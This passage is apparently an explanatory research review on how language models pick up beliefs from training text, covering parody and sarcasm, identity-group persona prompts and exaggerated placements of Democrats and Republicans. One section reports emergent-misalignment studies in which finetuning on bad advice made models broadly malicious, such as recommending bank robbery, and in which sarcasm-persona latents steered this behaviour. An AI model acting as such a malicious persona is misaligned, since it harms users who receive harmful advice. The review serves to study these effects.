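The scoring records only which reply ranks first, so a 20-point rise does not mean that a model would voice the belief in 20% more of its conversations. Wu and colleagues also measured how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something" and subtracted that from its score. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B then fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of what the model learned seems to be a tendency to produce a certain kind of sentence regardless of context.

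### Sam, Jordan and the worksheet

Wu and colleagues then tried four ways of presenting the same sentences in training: as the model's own replies to a user, as a report of what somebody called Sam had thought, as notes in a thought record the model was keeping, and as sample entries on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the shift at the untrained levels, in percentage points.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
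|---|---|---|---|
| Own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Even the worksheet kept at least half of the effect. Wu and colleagues think the ranking depends on whether the model produces the reactions as its own side of a conversation. The word "I" does not explain the ranking, because the first-person thought record had less effect than the report about Sam. Most pretraining text is not written as the model's side of a conversation, so a forum post there may have an effect closer to those in the lower rows.

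The researchers also rewrote the inventory to ask about Sam, and about a person called Jordan who never appeared in training. Under each presentation, a model's choices for itself, for Sam and for Jordan changed by similar amounts, never more than 2.4 points apart. Most of the change applied to all three, though training had a slightly larger effect on judgements about whoever had supplied the reactions, whether Sam or the model itself.

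Parody can only cause misattribution if one speaker's words change what a model expects of others, and in this experiment they did. But if the change applies to everybody, a model that learned from parodies of cyclists might expect motorists to scorn red lights too, which would not be a belief about cyclists in particular. Sam and Jordan did not belong to contrasting groups, so the experiment can't show whether a model would confine what it learned to one group.

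The training replies were sincere in tone, so the study shows that beliefs can spread from utterances but doesn't show that parody spreads them. GPT-4o made up all six versions of each reaction at once, so nobody actually held these beliefs, yet the models picked them up anyway. A parody that reads exactly like a sincere post should therefore have the same effect as a sincere one. The effect of a parody with visible signs of pretence is harder to predict, because a model might process it differently.

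Another difference is that each model saw reactions based on a single belief. In a further test with Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies. Replacements that expressed other beliefs made the result 6.2 points less specific to the target belief than neutral replacements did. Sincere cyclists who disagree with each other might similarly dilute the influence of parodists. But parodists tend to repeat the same stereotype, so their posts are more like the original training sets.

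### How researchers found sarcasm inside GPT-4o

Whether visible signs of pretence help depends partly on how the model processes them internally. OpenAI researchers found internal representations of sarcasm while studying emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become broadly malicious after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered this tendency in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI team produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

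To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder. As GPT-4o processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few patterns from a large stock:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and the a in front of it is the pattern's strength, which is usually zero. OpenAI's version had 2.1 million patterns but could use only 64 for any one token. This limit makes each pattern more likely to represent something recognisable. Researchers call the patterns latents or features, and work out what they represent by reading the passages in which they are most active.

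Steering tests whether a latent affects what the model does. The researchers add a multiple of its pattern to the list while the model is running,

h′ = h + αd,

and see how the answers change. A positive α turns the latent up and a negative α turns it down.

The team compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most. They then used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. The autoencoder was trained on the base model's activity on pretraining text, so these representations probably existed before GPT-4o was trained to be an assistant.

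### Three latents for sarcasm

The *sarcastic advice* latent is most active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice. One is a mock yoga lesson that tells the reader to fall forward and land on their neck. Another explains how an executive can foster a hostile workplace.

The *sarcasm in reported speech* latent responds to accounts of other people's sarcasm, including a politician's dig at the Conservatives and a football coach's interviews after his boss had been sent off. In all three web excerpts in the paper, the writer says that somebody is being sarcastic. The latent may therefore respond more to descriptions of sarcasm than to sarcasm itself, which would make it of little use for detecting deadpan parody.

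The *sarcasm in fiction* latent is more promising in this respect, because it responds to two excerpts that don't use the word "sarcastic". In one, a visitor tells his host that debasing the moral order of society is "the sole purpose of my visit". In the other, a designer who hasn't been paid writes that he "would be delighted" to work for more vague promises.

In chat data, all three latents activate most strongly on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant, and the researchers group them as "sarcastic persona" latents. Turning up any of them made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning them down reduced misalignment in the badly trained copies. The reported-speech latent could also cause factual errors, while the fiction latent most strongly affected how often the model gave satirical or absurd answers.

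Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured which of a million web documents activated the features most, using documents from Olmo 3's training corpus because the models' own training data is not public. Documents that activated the sarcasm features covered very different subjects but shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. The finetuned Gemma in the FanChuan experiments mostly failed to recognise parody when the subject changed, so a model may contain a more general representation of mockery than its performance as a parody detector suggests.

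### A separate place for jokes

If a model represents mockery separately from sincere speech, what it learns from jokes could stay out of its sincere answers. In Slocum and colleagues' conversations, the instruction to pretend kept false claims out of sincere answers in much the same way.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* does not test this, but a later experiment comes close. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers at Truthful AI wrote 8,000 short stories about people helping each other. The helper was polite in half of the stories and, depending on the experiment, sarcastic, dismissive or secretly harmful in the other half. Each type of helper also had a pointless quirk. For example, when told not to do something, the polite helper might start talking about bees and the sarcastic one about crows. The researchers also ran every experiment with the quirks swapped. They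 finetuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on the stories and then, in ordinary conversations, told it not to do something.

The assistant showed the polite helper's quirk more often than the rival's. The gap was widest when the rival was dismissive, with the polite helper's quirk appearing in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. It was smaller when the rival was sarcastic but helpful. When the researchers added a system prompt that made the assistant sarcastic, the sarcastic helper's quirk became more common than the polite helper's. The model had learned both quirks and associated each with a type of speaker.

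So a model can learn to keep what sarcastic people do partly separate from what polite people do, even without labels on the text. The researchers largely replicated the result in a base model, which matters because pretraining produces base models. But the effect in the base model was much weaker when they mixed the stories into text resembling a pretraining corpus. The sarcastic helpers who mentioned crows were also openly sarcastic and spoke as themselves, whereas a first-person parodist poses as someone else.

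A model can internally represent what a person wants without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied people who share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either praise or criticism. In six models, a simple classifier could identify which the person wanted from the network's internal activity. Yet three of the models often gave unrequested feedback to people who wanted praise. Qwen2.5-3B respected that wish only 65% of the time, and steering raised this to 98%. Kwon did not study sarcasm, but a model could similarly represent a post as a joke and still answer as if it were serious.

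### Training that never mentions sarcasm

The OpenAI experiments also support a less comforting reading. Some of the bad advice was cartoonishly wrong, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Nothing in it mentioned sarcasm or asked for a joke, but training on it tended to activate the reported-speech and fiction latents. The resulting models also gave satirical or absurd answers more often than models trained on subtly wrong advice, which tended to activate a latent for understatement instead. (The comparison used one training run per dataset.)

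The OpenAI team's explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and finetuning strengthens whichever ones make the new text easier to predict. Advice never to see a doctor is rare in sincere writing but common in satire, so a sarcastic character makes it easier to predict. When finetuning strengthens that character, the model also picks up the character's other habits.

Vetter and colleagues confirmed part of this when they found that training on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice strengthened sarcasm features in all four of their models. This differs somewhat from OpenAI's result, which linked sarcasm to obviously bad advice. The difference could come from the models, the datasets or how each team labelled its features.

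If this reading is right, storing jokes separately inside a model does not reliably keep them from appearing out of context. Finetuning on poor data that has nothing to do with humour could make satirical material more likely to appear in the model's answers, without the context that made it satire. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful finetuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The model would then be more likely to confuse a parodist with a believer, or the reverse.

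Human-written documents seem less likely to cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues finetuned models on the web documents that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. The documents did affect the models, since the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, they also turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the original content and tone. The share of misaligned answers never exceeded 4.6%, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. OpenAI's researchers also found no clear emergent misalignment from flawed human-written answers.

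So these experiments don't show that satire in pretraining makes assistants malicious. The two readings are compatible. By default, a model may keep sarcastic material out of its sincere answers, but the material is still there, and a system prompt or later training can bring it out. *Story Imprinting* showed that a system prompt can do this, but how often ordinary finetuning does it by accident is unknown.

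### The part of a satire that its author means

*Story Imprinting* also tested opinions, using another set of stories. In each, one character argued either for putting future generations first or for helping people alive today, while a second character asked questions and sometimes objected. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, linked the first character to an elite or a less prestigious university. After training, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions when the elite characters had favoured future generations, and to 21.1% when they had argued for people alive today. The assistant's views moved towards those of the elite characters, but the evaluation did not include questions about what people at Yale or Wichita State believe.

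That omission matters because a model can reject a view and still attribute it to the wrong people. One of the passages that most strongly activate OpenAI's sarcastic-advice latent is a satire on climate denial. It advises readers to ignore global warming, laugh at the evidence and drive an SUV to Walmart for bottled water, then adds, "This is the way of the GOP and the Tea Party alike."

The author doesn't mean the advice but presumably does mean the remark about Republicans. A model that treated the whole passage as sarcasm could avoid recommending that anyone ignore global warming and still learn the critic's exaggerated claim that Republicans ignore it. OpenAI's researchers tested the sarcasm latents on misaligned and absurd answers, and Wu and colleagues asked their models about Sam and Jordan. Neither study tested claims about groups, so neither shows whether a model attributes a view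 to a group when someone else voiced that view to mock the group.

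## Models speaking as members of identity groups

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman or a Baby Boomer. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared such answers with what members of a group say about themselves and with out-group imitation, which is what people outside the group write when asked to answer as its members. For some identities, the models' answers were more like the out-group imitations than what members said about themselves.

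### Why a label can bring out an outsider's view

Most web text doesn't record who wrote it. A blind man who posts about immigration has little reason to mention that he is blind, so a model can't connect his post with blind people. Phrases like "a blind person" occur mostly in text about blind people, and Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders are at least as likely to have written such text as members of the group. A prompt that tells a model to answer as a blind person uses such a phrase, so the model tends to draw on what people have written about the group.

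First-person parody would be a special case of this. Most cyclists don't begin their posts with "As a cyclist", but parodists often do, so that readers know who the joke is about. Parody could therefore make up a much larger share of posts in which the writer claims an identity than of cyclists' writing overall. But news reports, charity appeals and sincere complaints also describe groups from outside, and Wang and colleagues did not separate these sources. They compared answers and did not examine training data, so the mechanism is a plausible explanation of their results but was not directly tested.

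### What the study compared

The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 people with that identity and 100 people without it, all in the United States, for a total of 3,200. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all from 2023. The researchers told each model to speak from the perspective of someone with the identity and collected 100 answers per question.

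One question asked what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Two more asked for political opinions on topics where the groups being compared differed most in surveys. Other tasks involved annotation, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

The answers were free text, which can reveal what multiple choice would hide. GPT-4, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Such an answer could match blind people's position on immigration exactly and still sound like a sighted person's idea of how they think.

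### Measuring who a model sounds like

To compare meanings, Wang and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance between two embeddings a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is zero when they point in the same direction. For each model answer, the researchers found the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an outsider. If the distance to the nearest outsider was significantly smaller on average, they counted the model as closer to outsiders. They first removed explicit identity words, so that "as a woman" could not decide the result.

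This nearest-neighbour measure asks whether *anyone* in a group gave a similar answer. That is reasonable for a varied group, but a few odd answers in the human sample can have a large influence. Averaging the distance to all 100 answers avoids this problem and creates another. For embeddings of length one, the average distance from a model answer m to a group is

1 − |μ| cos θ,

where μ is the group's average embedding and θ is the angle between μ and m. The more a group's answers vary, the shorter μ becomes. If members vary more than outsiders, a model will therefore usually appear closer to the outsiders even when both averages point in the same direction.

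No single measure is clearly right, so Wang and colleagues used six. Four were the nearest and average distances, each calculated once with embeddings and once with overlapping words and word pairs. The other two compared ratings on a five-point scale, such as how hard an answer made life sound. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

### Where the models resembled outsiders

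Wang and colleagues tested four models on six measures, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about living with it. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because White Americans seldom mention their own race, while people with impaired vision and non-binary people are often discussed by outsiders.

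The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to outsiders' answers in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The annotation tasks showed no such effect because answers hardly differed between identities.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The six measures reuse the same answers, so 18 out of 24 is not like 18 successful replications. Members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly, so a model could be "closer to outsiders" by a very small margin. The difference between the two groups' answers was clearer for Black people and Black women, but neither is among the identities the study lists as misportrayed.

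Some of the human answers also seem to have come from chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that chatbots had probably written six of the outsiders' answers for non-binary people and two of the members' own. For women the figures were eight and zero. These answers could distort the nearest-neighbour measures in particular, since chatbot answers tend to resemble each other and one written by a chatbot might be the closest match for many of the model's. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), the average similarity between answers to a survey question was 0.535 for language models and 0.347 for people. For men and Millennials, more of the members' own answers were suspected, so the imbalance would not always favour the study's conclusion. A handful of answers would also barely affect the averages.

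### Names instead of labels

Authors' names often appear beside their own writing, so if explicit labels are the problem, names should help. Wang and colleagues tested eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller, by instructing models to speak exactly like the named person. Names usually moved the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups wrote, though a gap remained. Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names made less difference for White men and women.

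This fits the proposed mechanism, but the wording of the instruction changed along with the label. Names also can't indicate most of the identities the models portrayed badly, such as having impaired vision.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested names more widely in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, with five open models and up to 15 combinations of race and gender. When asked to describe themselves as "Ms. Garcia" rather than "a Hispanic woman", the models used fewer words that set the group apart. Giving the identity through a short mock interview had a similar effect. On survey questions, however, names did not bring the answers of the best model, OLMo-2-7B, any closer to real opinions. An interview that stated the identity explicitly reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers would score about 0.25. Names can also mislead, as when one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste",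 whose surname the researchers used for Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues expected the problem to persist in newer models trained in the same way. Nobody seems to have repeated their free-text comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so their counts come from models that developers have since replaced.

In the closest recent study, *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), models estimated a group's opinion without speaking as a member. The study used 120 online comments that women, men and non-binary people had rated for toxicity. Models and other people then estimated what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic. The three GPT models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.1, made smaller errors than individual people did, even when those people belonged to the group. A single estimate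 from a model was about as accurate as averaging the ratings of three to five women.

A model can do well on this test by predicting which comments most people dislike. To check whether the models captured anything about specific groups, Amin and colleagues also compared the estimated difference between two groups with the real one for each comment. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for estimates by members of those groups. It was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, though GPT-5.1 with less reasoning did about as well as people.

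Models can go wrong when they reason about who will be offended from who is being targeted. In one case, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. The true figure was 89%.

These results don't contradict the earlier study. Wang and colleagues also found no effect on tasks like rating toxicity, and a model may be able to estimate a group's average opinion but still write a stereotyped answer when asked to speak as a member of that group.

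### Loss of variety within groups

Wang and colleagues also found that the models flattened groups. All four gave less varied answers than real members did on nearly every measure. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants described more varied experiences, and one used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more probable, did not solve the problem. GPT-4's answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

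Flattening could make a model's answers resemble those of outsiders even if its training data contained no parody. Someone who knows little about a group is likely to mention the one thing everybody has heard about it, and so is a model that always gives the most typical answer.

The researchers blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful for pretraining, because a model that always predicted the most common opinion would do badly whenever the text expressed a rarer one. Andreas's small network reproduced the three kinds of author in its training text in roughly the right proportions.

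Finetuning is a more likely cause, and all four models were finetuned to follow instructions or chat. Amin and colleagues compared pretrained and finetuned versions of the same models on their toxicity task. The variance of Gemma 3 12B's estimates was about 0.033 before finetuning and 0.001 after. This evidence is indirect because the estimates were percentages rather than essays.

Some of the missing variety returns when researchers ask models for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models the profiles of real respondents to an American social survey. When the models chose one answer per person, the overall results differed from the real ones by 0.056 to 0.090, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. When they gave probabilities,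 the difference fell to between 0.011 and 0.023. But identity still predicted attitudes far more strongly in the models' answers than it does among real people, and the more capable models were no better.

### Effects of the persona prompt

A simpler explanation for why models might sound like outsiders is that both were playing a part in Wang and colleagues' study, while the members were speaking for themselves. Anyone told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision will probably assume that eyesight should matter to the answer, which a blind person asked the same question has no reason to assume. The study could have separated the two explanations by asking some members to write as a typical member of their own group. If blind members also began to mention their eyesight, the instruction would be at least partly responsible.

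Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, and in two they reminded the model that the identity was only one part of the person. The answers changed little except with GPT-3.5. But the researchers tested only one identity, Black women, and one question, about where the person likes to go on vacation. In all four versions, they also named the identity and asked the model to speak as a person with that identity.

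Changing the wording of a prompt can change the answer considerably. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked seven models to rate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch associated with young people. When told to answer as members of the group that speaks it, all seven rated it more favourably than Standard Dutch. They rated it less favourably when answering as outsiders. So the models distinguish the two perspectives, but this doesn't show that their version of the insider's view is accurate.

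### Sincere outsiders

Outsiders can misrepresent a group without joking. For *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Another model judged whether the reporter came across as an outsider. When GPT-4o wrote the interviews, the reporter did so in 6.5% of those set in the United States and 72.5% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Typical words in the Papua New Guinea interviews included "tribes" and "ceremonial". Travel writing tends to sound like this, so the pattern could arise without anyone mocking Papua New Guineans.

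*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared social media posts that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral wrote as disabled people with posts by disabled Reddit users. The models' posts were relentlessly uplifting and contained much less distress than the real ones. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if hostile parody were the main influence on these personas, since the posts would then often be ridiculous or unpleasant. Sincere but sentimental writing about disabled people could explain the uplifting tone, as could finetuning that discourages models from saying anything negative about a minority. Finetuning might also hide mockery that a model had learned, so cheerful posts don't prove that parody had no effect.

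Imitation may also teach a model something about the imitator. The LessWrong post *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* describes finetuning models on answers that one AI model wrote in the style of another. The finetuned models identified with the writer's model family 17.7 percentage points more than models trained on human text did. The imitation raised identification with the imitated model by only 0.3 points, although the finetuned models' writing style moved towards that model's. By analogy, a model trained on motorists' parodies of cyclists might learn some of the motorists' own outlook along with the caricature, but the experiment involved no human groups.

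## Models placing Democrats and Republicans on issues

Embeddings can show whether a model sounds more like a group's members or like outsiders, but not how much it exaggerates the group's views. Researchers can measure that exaggeration for American political parties because long-running surveys ask Democrats and Republicans to place their own opinions on numbered scales. If Republicans place themselves at 5 on average and a model places them at 6, the model is off by one point.

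Earlier studies mostly tested whether models could match survey results at all. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). According to *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), GPT-3 reproduced the overall distribution of opinions, and the correlations between them, reasonably well. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls. According to Chen and colleagues, they found that models' answers were closer to the views of some demographic groups than to those of others. A model can match the views of a whole population and still exaggerate the differences between parties, because placing Democrats too far left and Republicans too far right can cancel out in the total.

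### Ten questions and six models

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked at each party separately, using ten questions from the ANES. On nine of them, people choose a point on a scale from 1 to 7, for instance from a government health insurance plan (1) to private insurance (7). The tenth, on abortion, has four points. Higher numbers are always the more Republican answer.

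The survey asks people where they stand and where they would place each party. The answers give the average position of people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans, and the public's guesses about the parties' positions. Jeoung and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B place the parties too, running each question 20 times.

The table gives the Republican average first, then the Democratic one. The last row averages the distance between the parties over all nine seven-point questions, a figure the paper does not report.

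| Question | Voters' own positions | People's guesses | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 4.90 / 3.10 | 5.13 / 2.88 | 6.90 / 2.30 | 7.00 / 3.00 |
| Defence spending | 4.69 / 3.68 | 5.12 / 3.63 | 6.70 / 4.10 | 5.00 / 3.00 |
| Women's role | 2.83 / 2.56 | 3.74 / 2.95 | 3.60 / 1.00 | 4.00 / 1.00 |
| Rights of the accused | 4.56 / 4.07 | 4.09 / 3.37 | 6.25 / 3.20 | 4.00 / 4.00 |
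| Average distance | 1.13 | 1.52 | 3.70 | 2.15 |

People overestimated the distance between the parties by about a third. Llama 2 nearly doubled it and GPT-3.5 more than tripled it.

### A formula for exaggeration

Jeoung and colleagues also express the exaggeration as a single number, using a formula from an economic theory of stereotypes by Bordalo and colleagues. Call the number g. Then

predicted mean = (1 + g) × the group's true mean − g × the other group's true mean.

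Suppose Republicans really average 5, Democrats average 3, and a model places Republicans at 6. Then 6 = 5(1 + g) − 3g = 5 + 2g, so g = 0.5. The model has overshot by half the real distance between the groups. A perfect prediction gives g = 0, and a negative g means the model placed the group too close to the other one. On health insurance, GPT-3.5's placement of Republicans gives g = 1.11, while people's guesses give 0.13.

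Averaged over the ten questions, g was 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini, 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.86 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama 3, compared with 0.44 for people's guesses. On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, but a single question can distort these averages. The formula divides by the real distance between the parties, so a modest error produces a very large g when the parties hardly differ. On women's role, the two parties' voters are only about a quarter of a point apart, and g for people's guesses is 3.26. Without that question, the human average falls to 0.13 and GPT-4's rises to about 1.0, so the difference between GPT-4 and people is larger than in the published averages.

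The published g also covers only the placement of Republicans. It therefore leaves out the larger of two errors found in a separate check, in which GPT-4 placed Democrats about 1.5 points too far left on average and Republicans about half a point too far right.

There were exceptions. Llama 2 placed both parties at exactly 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes, although the parties actually differ. It also placed Republicans slightly too far left on the general liberal–conservative scale, and by a larger margin on government services and aid to Black Americans. GPT-4 placed Republicans almost exactly right on women's role and aid to Black Americans.

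The results were milder on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about what matters to people when they judge right and wrong. The data came from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats and included no human guesses. Average g ranged from −0.33 for Llama 3 to 0.90 for Qwen, and Llama 2 was nearly accurate at 0.02. Most models exaggerated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, which earlier research had linked to conservatives. They distorted Republicans' views on harm and purity very little.

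Jeoung and colleagues connect these errors to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a group by whatever sets it apart. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with fewer than 2% of people worldwide, so red hair becomes part of the stereotype even though most people of Irish descent don't have it. Something similar may have happened with defence spending. The most common Republican answer was 4, but the most distinctive was 6, which Republicans gave 2.36 times as often as Democrats. Four models placed Republicans between 0.3 and 2.0 points too high on this question. On the liberal–conservative scale, where the most common answer was also the most distinctive, the largest error was 0.9. This comparison covers only two questions. Parodists also select what sets a group apart, so parody in the training text could produce this kind of error, but so could sincere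 writing that relies on stereotypes.

The researchers also tried warning the models about the heuristic, asking them for reasons, and asking them to revise their first answers. On the ANES questions, these prompts cut GPT-4's score on a measure of stereotyping from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the survey data. That measure also tends to fall when a model's 20 answers become more varied, so the placements may not have become more accurate.

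### Voters are not their parties

The main weakness of the design is that survey respondents placed themselves, while the models placed the party. A party's leaders and platform may be well to the left or right of its voters. A model that described the parties perfectly would then appear to exaggerate their voters' views. The prompts add to the confusion because they filled the blank with "Democrats" or "Republicans", which could mean the party or its voters.

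People's guesses are partial evidence against this objection, because respondents were also placing the parties. If the parties were as far apart as GPT-3.5's answers imply, the public would presumably have noticed, but respondents put them only slightly further apart than the voters.

But the public's guesses are an imperfect standard. Someone who doesn't know where a party stands may choose the middle of the scale, which pulls the average guess inwards. The averages must also pool many years of surveys, since the ANES file covers 1948 to 2020 and the sample for a single question includes as many as 22,629 Democrats. The prompts name no year, and a model would probably describe the parties as they have been recently, when they have been further apart than in the 1970s. Expert ratings of both parties in a particular year would be a better standard.

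Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 500 American partisans six questions about environmentally friendly shopping and had GPT-4o answer them as a typical member of each party. On a five-point scale, real Republicans averaged 3.73, and GPT-4o answering as a Republican averaged 3.08. Real Democrats averaged 4.15, and GPT-4o answering as a Democrat averaged 4.58. The formula gives g = 1.5 for Republicans and 1.0 for Democrats, though the small real distance between the parties inflates both figures. A difference between voters and parties can't explain this result, because GPT-4o was answering as a voter.

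The participants also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, while GPT-4o's were off by 0.61. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by 0.24, less than GPT-4o's 0.56. A ten-minute conversation with the exaggerated Republican bot made Democrats' beliefs about Republicans more accurate, because those beliefs had been even further from the truth than the bot's answers.

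### Caricature in free text

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a way to measure how a model writes in a partisan's voice, which survey scales can't capture. They define a caricature by two properties. Individuation means a reader could tell the persona's text from an ordinary person's on the same topic. Exaggeration means the persona's defining characteristics crowd out the topic. For example, when GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mostly about identity.

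To test for individuation, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the persona's answers from those that GPT-4 gave as simply "a person". To measure exaggeration, they identified the words that distinguish the persona in general from the topic in general, and used embeddings to draw a line from the topic's words to the persona's. If c is a text's average similarity to that direction, the score is

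[c(persona on topic) − c(person on topic)] / [c(persona, no topic) − c(person on topic)].

A score of 0 means the persona sounds like anyone else discussing the topic, and a score of 1 means it sounds as it would if it had been given no topic.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in simulated online comments and in simulated interviews with questions from OpinionQA. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both settings. Broad, uncontroversial subjects such as health led to more caricature than specific ones, perhaps because broad subjects give the model less to write about besides the persona.

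The measure uses no text by real people, so it can show that GPT-4's conservative persona keeps returning to conservatism, but not whether real conservatives do so less. It can also miss a stereotype. GPT-4's comments as a woman included a rave review of a vacuum cleaner, yet that persona scored low. The measure compares a persona with its own default, and the woman's default already contained the stereotype.

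### Life stories instead of labels

If a party label alone leads models to stereotype, a fuller description of the person might help. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models without chat training write roughly 40,000 fictional life stories. The stories were written as interviews and averaged about 2,500 tokens. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or turned into gibberish. The researchers then matched the invented people to real survey respondents by party and demographics, and had models answer questions as the invented people.

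The questions came from three studies of how partisans see each other and did not cover issues such as health insurance. In the first study, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence, and their ratings of the same party differed by about 1.6 points. Given a plain list of demographic facts, the model Mistral Small produced differences of only 0.05 and 0.12, so it almost completely missed the hostility between the parties. With life stories, the differences rose to 1.02 and 1.07, which was still too low.

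Another study looked at how negatively people think the other party views them. Real members of one party overestimated this by 1.18 points. Qwen2 72B gave an overestimate of 4.45 points with the list of bare facts and 2.72 with life stories. Llama 3.1 70B got the direction wrong with the list (−0.77) but came close with life stories (1.01). Given the same bare facts, different models can therefore exaggerate political division, fail to reproduce it or reverse it.

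Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a method in which the model first analyses each life story as a psychologist or political scientist might. Its average ratings of the parties were fairly accurate, but its simulated partisans agreed with each other far too much. As a result, the standardised difference between the parties was about 3.7, compared with 2.2 among real people. Comparing only the averages would not reveal this error.

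The improvement from life stories fits the idea that party labels lead models to draw on outsiders' imitations of a group. But the stories also give a model thousands of extra words about one person, and longer stories worked better than short ones. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the stories help by replacing an outsider's view of Republicans or by adding detail. A model that matches a party better also may not match individuals better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) used data from the same study of how partisans think they are seen, and found that GPT-5.4's answers correlated only weakly with real ones (0.19 to 0.26).

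### What newer models get right

Nobody seems to have repeated Jeoung and colleagues' comparison using models from late 2026, but several studies test related abilities. Chen and colleagues give an example of models exaggerating the link between politics and opinion. In a US survey, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to 67%.

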